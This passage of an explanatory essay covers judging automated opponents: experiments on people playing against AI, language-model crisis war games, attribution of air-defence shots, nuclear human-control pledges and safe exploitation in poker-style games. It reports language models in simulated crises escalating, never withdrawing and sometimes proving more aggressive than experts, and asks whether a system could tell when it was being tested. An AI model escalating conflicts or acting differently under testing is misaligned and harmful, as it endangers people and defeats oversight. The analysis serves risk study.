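| "An AI" | −3.2, not significant |

Telling participants that they faced "an AI" had no detectable effect on their bidding, but telling them what the AI aimed to do did. In terms of types, "an AI" barely changes the prior, while "trained to play optimally" moves probability towards types that will not make costly mistakes. That description seems to have worked mainly by discouraging people from raising their bids when they were already ahead. Most participants, including 61% of those who knew for certain that they faced a human, guessed afterwards that they had played an AI. The descriptions therefore affected bidding even though many people seem to have doubted them. Ferraz and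 Houf assigned the descriptions by session, so other differences between sessions could have contributed to the effect.

Earlier research on games where both sides can gain from cooperating often found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, an effect called the machine penalty. In an online experiment with 3,552 people, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found less fairness, trust and cooperation when a language model was involved (*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*). However, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that people cooperated with AI agents that behaved fairly about as much as with other people. Agents that behaved selfishly or altruistically did not reach that level of cooperation.

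Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 or another person. Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. With a chat before every round, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 about 8 percentage points more than with a person, although the gap faded in the last three games. No group played against a person without chatting, so the experiment cannot show whether people cooperate less with a machine than with a person when they can't communicate.

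Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people followed when they could chat before every round. Against a person, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, at 40%. Against GPT-5.2, the most common was unconditional cooperation, also at 40%, and nobody seemed to use tit-for-tat. Players cooperated throughout most games, so the estimates cannot cleanly separate these two strategies, as with the Copier and the Avenger.

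The experiment also gives some evidence on whether people are right to take a machine's threat more seriously than a person's. People who had threatened to punish defection did so only about half the time when their partner defected. GPT-5.2 followed the rules it stated and punished defection for longer than people did. But the stakes were small, and a language model that follows through in a prisoner's dilemma may not do so when it controls weapons.

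### Simulated crises

Each survey respondent answered once, but in a crisis each side responds to the other's latest move. War games let researchers observe that exchange. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes an early game that RAND ran with autonomous forces on both sides. Human players gave their systems more or less autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. According to the findings, which DefenceTalk reprinted, deterrence used to depend mostly on humans understanding other humans, but now requires several other kinds of understanding too. For example, a person may have to work out what a machine will do, and a machine may have to recognise that a person is trying to de-escalate.

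This was a single game, played before language models could act as a head of state. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared national-security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their responses.

In Payne's 2026 crisis games, where a language model led each side, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model chose to give way or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although some reduced the level of violence. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides found each other's threats credible. *Delegating Destruction*, by contrast, found that people were slightly more willing to back down from an automated threat. A government that automated its retaliation to frighten a human leader might therefore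 get a different response if a language model were making that leader's decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also tests models on scenarios about nuclear proliferation and arms control.

Simulations like these are useful for finding types to add to an analyst's list. Before Payne's games, an analyst might not have thought to ask whether a system behaves differently when a crisis has a deadline. Games with human players can also show which signals commanders tend to misread.

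These games are much weaker evidence of how likely a real system is to behave in a given way. The designers choose the options, the scoring and the rate of random accidents, so the accident rate in a game is not evidence of the rate in real hardware. A language model that plays a president also has little in common with the narrow program inside an air-defence battery. Even if a rival did use a language model, its instructions and extra training would probably differ from those in the experiments, and Lamparth and colleagues' results suggest that such differences matter.

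### Telling an error from a policy

Suppose an automated air-defence battery on a disputed border fires at an aircraft that has just crossed the line. The analysts on the other side consider two explanations. The owner may have given the battery a "fire on entry" rule, under which it fires at 90% of the aircraft that enter. Otherwise, the battery should hold its fire and shoots only by mistake, in a share ε of entries. If the prior probability of the rule is 0.1, then

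$$\Pr(\text{rule}\mid \text{fired})=\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\,\varepsilon}.$$

The probability of the rule rises to 0.91 if mistakes occur in 1% of entries, but only to 0.5 if they occur in 10%. How strongly the shot suggests a hostile rule therefore depends on how often the battery makes mistakes. The table shows how the next entry changes these probabilities.

| What the analysts have seen | Errors in 1% of entries | Errors in 10% of entries |
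|---|---|---|
| One shot | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| One shot, then an entry without a shot | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Shots at two entries in a row | 0.999 | 0.90 |

An outsider seldom knows the error rate. If the analysts think that 1% and 10% are equally likely, one shot raises the probability of the rule to 0.65. The shot is also evidence that the battery is error-prone, since a mistake is ten times as likely at the higher rate. They should expect it to fire at the next aircraft with a probability of about 0.61, which matters more to a pilot deciding whether to cross than the reason for the first shot.

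A shot can look more deliberate if earlier aircraft crossed without drawing fire. Suppose 20 had done so. A rule that fires at 90% of entries was almost certainly not in force then, so the prior probability of 0.1 now has to be the chance that the owner has just introduced it. Twenty entries without a shot are also nearly seven times as probable if the error rate is 1% as if it is 10%, so a mistake is a less likely explanation than before. A shot at the twenty-first aircraft then raises the probability of the rule to 0.82.

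The public respondents in *Delegating Destruction* thought automation made accidents more likely. People who believe this should find an automated threat more frightening, but infer less about intent once the machine has fired. If they think a human crew errs 1% of the time and a machine 10%, then after the same shot they should put the probability of a deliberate rule at 0.91 for the crew and 0.5 for the machine. An owner who wanted to attack and then deny it could exploit this.

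The shooting-down of a British Tornado in March 2003 shows how much the prior matters. During the American-led invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery destroyed the aircraft as it returned to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to a British Ministry of Defence inquiry published in 2004, the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The Patriot crew received no identification signal from the aircraft and had no direct link to headquarters for a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

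Britain had no reason to suspect that the United States had a policy of shooting at British aircraft, because the two countries were allies. Even if a British analyst had given such a policy one chance in a million, and had thought that Patriots mistakenly fired on only one friendly aircraft in 10,000, the shot would have raised the probability of the policy to less than 1%. If the aircraft had belonged to a hostile neighbour of the country that owned the battery, the same evidence could have looked like an act of war.

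An error can be random or systematic, and the two lead to different forecasts. A random fault could affect any aircraft. The Tornado's loss was systematic, because the classification criteria were broad enough to fit an aircraft, and another one on a similar path without a working identification signal would also have been at risk. The misclassification was therefore part of the battery's policy, although nobody had intended it. Ten days later, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. RAND recommends studying such cases to learn about failures in more advanced systems.

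An article from NDU Press (2023) distinguishes accidental escalation, which results from events nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but does not intend to escalate. An air-defence battery that misidentifies an airliner as a bomber causes accidental escalation. If the battery's owner regards "fire on entry" as routine border control and the neighbour regards it as an attack, the result is inadvertent escalation. Fixing the software prevents a repeat of the misidentification, but the inadvertent escalation continues until the owner changes its rule or the neighbour changes its interpretation.

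The owner's claim that the shot was a mistake is weak evidence, since an owner that had ordered it would say the same. Actions that a guilty owner would avoid are better evidence. Suppose an owner whose battery had malfunctioned would open its logs to inspectors 60% of the time, and one that had set the rule would do so only 10% of the time. Opening the logs, even before anyone reads them, then divides the odds of a deliberate rule by six. This lowers its probability from 0.91 to 0.63 if errors are rare, and from 0.5 to 0.14 if they are common. Reading the logs might settle the matter, unless the owner had altered them.

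### Promises to keep humans in control of launch

An attribution mistake would be most dangerous if it concerned a nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Russia, which once operated Perimeter and may still, has made no such pledge.

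These are political commitments, not treaties, and wider arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that states may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on most other nuclear or AI questions. Perry World House has started a project to find measures that Washington, Beijing and other nuclear powers might accept.

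A pledge that a human will make the launch decision still allows earlier steps to be automated. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and that the United States is modernising its nuclear command systems as a whole. Advances in AI could improve how those systems process and verify information before it reaches a decision-maker. A leader who made the final decision would then depend on a machine's assessment of what was happening.

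The Patriot crew decided to fire at the Tornado, so a rule requiring human control would not have prevented the shot. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. The outcomes differed because Petrov doubted the machine and the Patriot crew did not. A pledge of human control does nothing to reduce automation bias, the tendency of people who work with computers to trust them too much.

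Recent proposals concentrate on what human control should mean in practice, as does the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) argues that AI is entering nuclear systems before the safeguards to manage the consequences exist. It calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its own systems for ways AI could cause a failure.

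A rival can hardly judge from behaviour whether a state is keeping its pledge, since a launch system that is never triggered leaves no record, whether or not it is automated. *Delegating Destruction* also suggests a reason to break or withhold a pledge, since some people are more willing to back down from an automated threat. The MPs, who are closer to the decisions, did not find the automated threat significantly more credible, which weakens that reason. A state that automated in secret would not gain this advantage.

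## Choosing an action when the model may be wrong

After weighing three possible policies against three incursions, the patrol analysts put the chance that the system would answer the next boat at 0.57. Whether the boat should cross then depends on the payoffs. Suppose a crossing gains the captain 4 if no drone comes and loses 6 if one does, while staying out pays nothing. If p is the probability of an answer, crossing earns on average

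$$4(1-p) - 6p = 4 - 10p.$$

The average gain from a crossing is zero when p is 0.4, the break-even belief. At 0.57 a crossing loses 1.7 on average, so the captain should stay out. For a gain G and a loss L, the break-even belief is G/(G + L).

### How stakes and doubt change the choice

The table keeps the forecast at 0.57 and changes only the payoffs.

| Gain if unanswered | Loss if answered | Break-even belief | Average payoff from crossing |
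|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.40 | −1.7 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.625 | +0.9 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.06 | −32.5 |

Working out the break-even belief first shows how accurate the forecast has to be. In the last row, the captain's best choice is the same whether the true figure is 0.6 or 0.65, but in the middle row the captain should cross at 0.6 and stay out at 0.65.

The forecast also assumes that the analysts' model is right. Suppose the patrol's owner may have just installed a program that answers every boat. With a gain of 10, a 13% chance of this is enough to push the forecast past 0.625 and reverse the decision to cross. With the original payoffs, the analysts stay out, so the mistake to worry about is missing a program that never answers. The probability of such a program would have to reach 30% before crossing became worthwhile. The decision to stay out is therefore less sensitive to these errors than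 the decision to cross, although both rest on the same forecast.

### When information is worth its price

A crossing earns −5 on average against Strict, −1 against Selective and 3 against Lax, the three policies on the analysts' list. Learning the policy would therefore change the captain's behaviour only if it turned out to be Lax, which has a posterior probability of 0.03. Knowing the policy is worth about 0.03 × 3, or 0.1 a crossing. The next crossing loses 1.7 on average, so even if it revealed the policy, the captain would need about 17 more crossings to recover the loss.

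Before the first incursion, when Lax had a probability of 0.3, knowing the policy was worth 0.9 a crossing and a trial crossing lost only 0.6 on average. A trial that revealed the policy would have made up its loss by the next crossing. Real trials reveal less, so a captain should accept an average loss of at most 0.9 for each crossing that remains after the trial.

### Exploiting an opponent and staying safe

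So far, the patrol's answer rate has not depended on how the captain decides. But an opponent in a game of pure conflict may notice what the other side is doing and change its play.

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors thinks that the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If that is right, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. If the opponent switches to always playing scissors, the player loses 1 point a round. Equilibrium play, which uses each move a third of the time, averages 0 against any opponent. The exploitability of a strategy is the most it can lose, on average, compared with equilibrium play. It is 1 point a round for always playing paper and 0 for equilibrium play.

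The player could mix the two by playing paper in one round out of three and the equilibrium in the others, which divides both the gain and the exploitability by three. Playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third is a better compromise, because the rock partly protects the player against scissors.

| Policy | Average if the model is right | Average in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |
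| Paper one round in three, otherwise equilibrium | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| Two-thirds paper, one-third rock | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |

The trade-off is less favourable in some games. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that in matching pennies, each unit of payoff a player gains by trusting a correct belief adds one unit to the possible shortfall if the belief is wrong.

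Exploiting an opponent also reveals information. Nashed and Zilberstein point out that a player who exploits a weakness immediately may lose the chance of a bigger gain later. If the opponent notices the constant paper after ten rounds and switches to scissors, and the player takes three rounds to notice, the player gains 2.5 and then loses 3.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a general way to compute such compromises. They imagine a player who has a model of an older version of the opponent's program and suspects that its designer has made small changes. The player might expect the new version to play 75% of hands exactly as before and to do something unknown in the rest. The method treats this as a game in its own right. A hidden random draw forces the opponent to follow the model with probability p, and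 otherwise the opponent plays as well as it can against the player. In symbols, the pair of strategies satisfies

$$\sigma_1 \in BR\big(p\,\sigma_{\text{fix}} + (1-p)\,\sigma_2\big), \qquad \sigma_2 \in BR(\sigma_1),$$

where BR means the set of best responses, σ_fix is the model, σ₁ is the player's strategy and σ₂ is the opponent's free play. The player's half of the solution is the restricted Nash response. Johanson and colleagues proved that no other strategy with the same exploitability or less earns more against the model.

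In the rock-paper-scissors example, the response is equilibrium play if p is below two-thirds, and always paper if p is above eight-ninths. When p is 75%, the response is two-thirds paper and one-third rock.

The researchers tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which every bet has a fixed size. They built a best response and a restricted response to each of seven poker programs, then played each response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program. The table gives winnings for four of the targets in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750.

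| Target | Best response: against target | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: average over all eight | Near-equilibrium program: against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 | 70 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |

The best responses did well against their targets and badly against nearly everyone else. The restricted responses kept much of the gain, except against the very weak A60 and A80, and lost far less against other opponents. They still did worse when the model was wrong. The strategy built for A60 averaged 7 against the other seven programs, compared with 51 for the near-equilibrium program.

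These numbers are dated, since the programs are from 2007 or earlier and researchers announced in 2015 that they had solved this form of poker. Johanson and colleagues typically built each model from five million hands, which an outsider rarely has. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, restricted Nash response needs many observations and can overfit the model. Johanson and Bowling's data biased response (2009) addresses both problems by setting the degree of trust in the model separately at each decision point. Later work, such as *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021), extended robust responses to very large games.

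### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A player can also exploit an opponent without ever expecting to do worse overall than equilibrium play. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed how in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, having earlier conjectured that it was impossible. Their method tracks gifts, which are moves that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against equilibrium play. The player keeps a running balance of the gains from gifts and deviates from equilibrium only when that balance covers the deviation's worst-case loss.

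Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move earns the opponent 0 on average against the equilibrium. Suppose the game had a fourth move, Pass, which loses 1 to each of the others. If the opponent passes against equilibrium play, the player's allowance rises by 1, which is enough to risk one round of paper. If the opponent answers with scissors, the allowance returns to 0 and the player goes back to equilibrium. A lucky win during equilibrium play adds nothing to the allowance, because luck evens out over many rounds.

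The method needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for a large game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) therefore sets the floor at the worst-case payoff of the player's existing strategy instead. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also argues that the older standard is too strict, because strategies for large games are somewhat exploitable even when they aren't designed to exploit anyone.

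### Checking the strategy instead of the model

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, July 2026) presents a method that relies on a check of the strategy rather than on trust in the model. The program tracks how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation, and treats a habit as real only when the statistical evidence shows that it clearly differs from equilibrium play. It then computes restricted responses at several levels of trust in the model. Before playing any of them, it calculates the most a perfect opponent could win against the complete strategy, and rejects the strategy if that figure exceeds a set limit.

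One method exploits its model of the opponent but limits how much a perfect opponent could win from it. It was tested in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, over 800 hands against each of 24 flawed opponents, with a limit of 0.15 chips a hand. It earned 0.209 chips a hand by the end, compared with 0.034 for a method that waits for proof of profit before exploiting at all. A player with perfect knowledge of each opponent would have earned 1.169. A third method, which tossed a coin to choose between equilibrium play and the best response to the same model, earned slightly more, 0.227, but a perfect opponent could have won 2.04 chips a hand from it, nearly 14 times the limit.

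Li and Huang also tested their program against an opponent that first showed an obvious weakness and then switched to punishing whoever exploited it. Their program lost 0.009 chips a hand on average, while the same program without a budget lost 1.25.

A mistaken model can therefore reduce the program's gains but can't push its expected loss over the budget. The budget applies to each hand, though, so over 800 hands the program could still lose an expected total of 120 chips to a perfect opponent, which Ganzfried and Sandholm's allowance would not permit. Both methods need a zero-sum game with known payoffs. Li and Huang's also needs a game small enough to compute the worst case exactly, which nobody can do for a patrol.

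The program also needed a lot of data. Detecting that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% took about 1,000 observations of the relevant situation, but that situation came up only tens of times in 800 hands. When small flaws were spread across the opponent's whole strategy, the program exploited one of twelve opponents after 800 hands and seven of them after 5,000.

### Will the model ever become accurate?

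A common approach in poker draws a handful of possible opponent strategies at random before the match, updates their probabilities during play, and plays the best response to their weighted average. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows that this can keep failing however long the match lasts, even against an opponent that never changes strategy.

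Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, and the three sampled strategies are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The plain average of the three is exactly the opponent's true strategy. But one round of each move has probability 0.032 under the first strategy, 0.018 under the second and 0.030 under the third. After 100 rounds of each, the first is more than 600 times as probable as the third, and the second is far less probable than either. The player becomes almost certain of the first strategy, plays scissors every round and expects to earn about 0.2 a round. Against the true strategy, scissors earns 0 on average, and always playing it is highly exploitable.

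Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible strategies for the most probable one, which is tractable. He tested it in Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting, against 100 randomly generated opponents. After 3,000 hands it earned an average of $0.573 a hand, against $0.576 for a player who knew each opponent's strategy. The best sampling method earned $0.557 and the best equilibrium strategy $0.173. The improvement over sampling is small, and the opponents came from the same prior that the program used. The gap between any model and equilibrium play is larger, and shows how much a cautious player can give up against weak opponents.

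The model is guaranteed to converge on the truth provided that the player's observations can distinguish every possible opponent and the player keeps using the strategies that produce those observations. Playing best responses doesn't ensure that the player keeps using them. For example, a player who always bets with a king never learns what the opponent would have done after a check.

A poker player who folds never sees the opponent's cards, so getting this missing information often means risking more chips. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) measures how much of this hidden behaviour a player can observe without falling below a guaranteed minimum payoff.

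### Simulating the counterpart before each move

These guarantees are harder to obtain in bargaining, because both sides can gain from a deal and the possible messages are endless. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) proves that no single negotiating policy is best against every opponent. The paper also reports that models did not adapt well by themselves. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash haggled over 20 rounds and could see the earlier rounds, their results mostly stayed flat.

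In the main game, a seller with a production cost of 43 meets a buyer with a budget of 63, and neither knows the other's figure. If they agree on a price, they share the difference between the two figures. Otherwise, both get nothing. Before each message, the researchers' agent goes through four steps.

1. A second language model reads all past rounds, summarises how the opponent behaves and takes over its role.
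2. The agent thinks of five strategies and writes a message for each.
3. It plays out the rest of the negotiation for each message against the simulated opponent.
4. It sends the message that led to the best result.

The table shows how much three models gained over their ordinary performance, in points on the paper's scale. The opponents were language models that also remembered earlier rounds.

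| Model and role | Thinking for longer | Rating five messages without simulation | Simulating the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | not available | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | not available | +10.6 | +14.7 |

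Across this game and a second one in which the agents traded resources, simulation came first in 11 of 12 comparisons. Several of the leads, including Qwen3's as a seller, are smaller than the margins of error, and each figure averages only ten runs. The simulated opponent picked the right message more often as the history grew, which suggests that the agent was learning about its opponent. In a separate test with Gemini, considering four messages used about 11 times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) as ordinary play and gained 12.1 points, while considering ten used about 29 times as many and gained 12.7.

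Liu and colleagues also prove that the loss from an inaccurate simulation is at most twice the sum of its errors at each of the opponent's turns. The bound is twice the sum because the errors can make the chosen policy look too good and a better one look too bad. With an error of 0.02 at each of five turns, the agent can lose up to 0.2 on a scale where the best possible payoff is 1. With an error of 0.1 at each turn, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

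When the opponent's response is uncertain, the simulator is instructed to assume the best outcome for the agent. This is sensible in repeated haggling, because an over-ambitious offer loses one deal and the agent learns from it. An agent that planned a crossing of the strait this way would discover its mistakes when it encountered drones.

### Playing safe, and the threats that exploit it

The Alignment Forum post *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games* gives a good argument for ignoring the model in such games. If the opponent is rational and correctly foresees what the player will do, no strategy can give the player more than the equilibrium payoff, which equilibrium play already guarantees. Deviating is worthwhile only if there is current evidence that the opponent is weaker than this argument assumes. A player should return to equilibrium when the model's forecasts start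 to fail, when no type on the list fits the opponent's record, or when the supposed weakness is one that a clever opponent would want to display.

The argument for worst-case play breaks down outside pure conflict, because the counterpart doesn't always gain when the player loses. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that a worst-case rule assumes others will hurt the player even against their own interests, which makes play far too cautious. It proposes assuming that others are rational with a set probability and might do anything otherwise. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* similarly lets a player choose how much to trust the forecast and set a limit on how much to risk.

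Excessive caution also invites threats. Suppose the patrol's owner threatens to sink the next boat, a loss of 100 for the captain. A captain who plans for the worst case stays out, however doubtful the threat is. Over 50 disputes worth 4 each, that captain gives up 200, perhaps to an owner who never intended to sink anything. A captain who uses the break-even belief stays out only if they think the threat has more than a 3.8% chance of being real, so the owner has to make it more believable than that to keep them out.

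But the owner could raise the threatened loss to 1,000, which lowers the break-even belief to 0.4%. The captain needs to consider how likely the larger threat is to be real. It is usually less likely than the smaller one, because carrying it out would also hurt the owner more. This reasoning is weaker if an automated system that nobody can stop would carry out the threat.

Another drawback of giving way is that an owner who sees a bluff succeed will probably bluff again. If a successful bluff gains the owner 4 and a failed one loses it 2, bluffing has no expected gain once captains cross in at least two-thirds of disputes. Crossing that often is sensible only when captains have good grounds to think that most such threats are empty and that they could survive a real one.

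### Judging someone else's assessment

A minister or manager often receives a confident assessment of an opaque counterpart without seeing the record it is based on. These questions test whether the assessment is sound.

1. Which situations does the record cover, and is the forecast about one of them? A forecast about a crisis that rests on peacetime behaviour needs a separate argument.
2. Is it the same system throughout? The assessment should give the date of the last known update and the evidence since then.
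3. What other policies did the analysts consider, and would each have produced a different record? If two would have produced the same one, the analysts can't choose between them.
4. How well did the model predict behaviour that the analysts had held back, including whole conditions such as night or bad weather?
5. Who would benefit from being mistaken for this type, and could the system tell when someone was testing it?
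6. Do the probabilities come with the assumptions behind them, such as the error rate of the sensors or the prior on a hostile policy?
7. How far is the forecast from the break-even belief, and what mistake would carry it across?
8. What is the worst loss if the assessment is wrong, and can anyone reverse it?
9. Have decisions based on this kind of assessment turned out better than a simple default?

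The forecast of 0.57 does badly on most of these questions because it rests on three incursions and three guessed policies, and nobody recorded the time of day. It does well on the seventh question at the original payoffs, where the captain should stay out unless there is at least a 30% chance that the patrol has stopped answering. If the gain is 10, the captain should ask for a better forecast before crossing.
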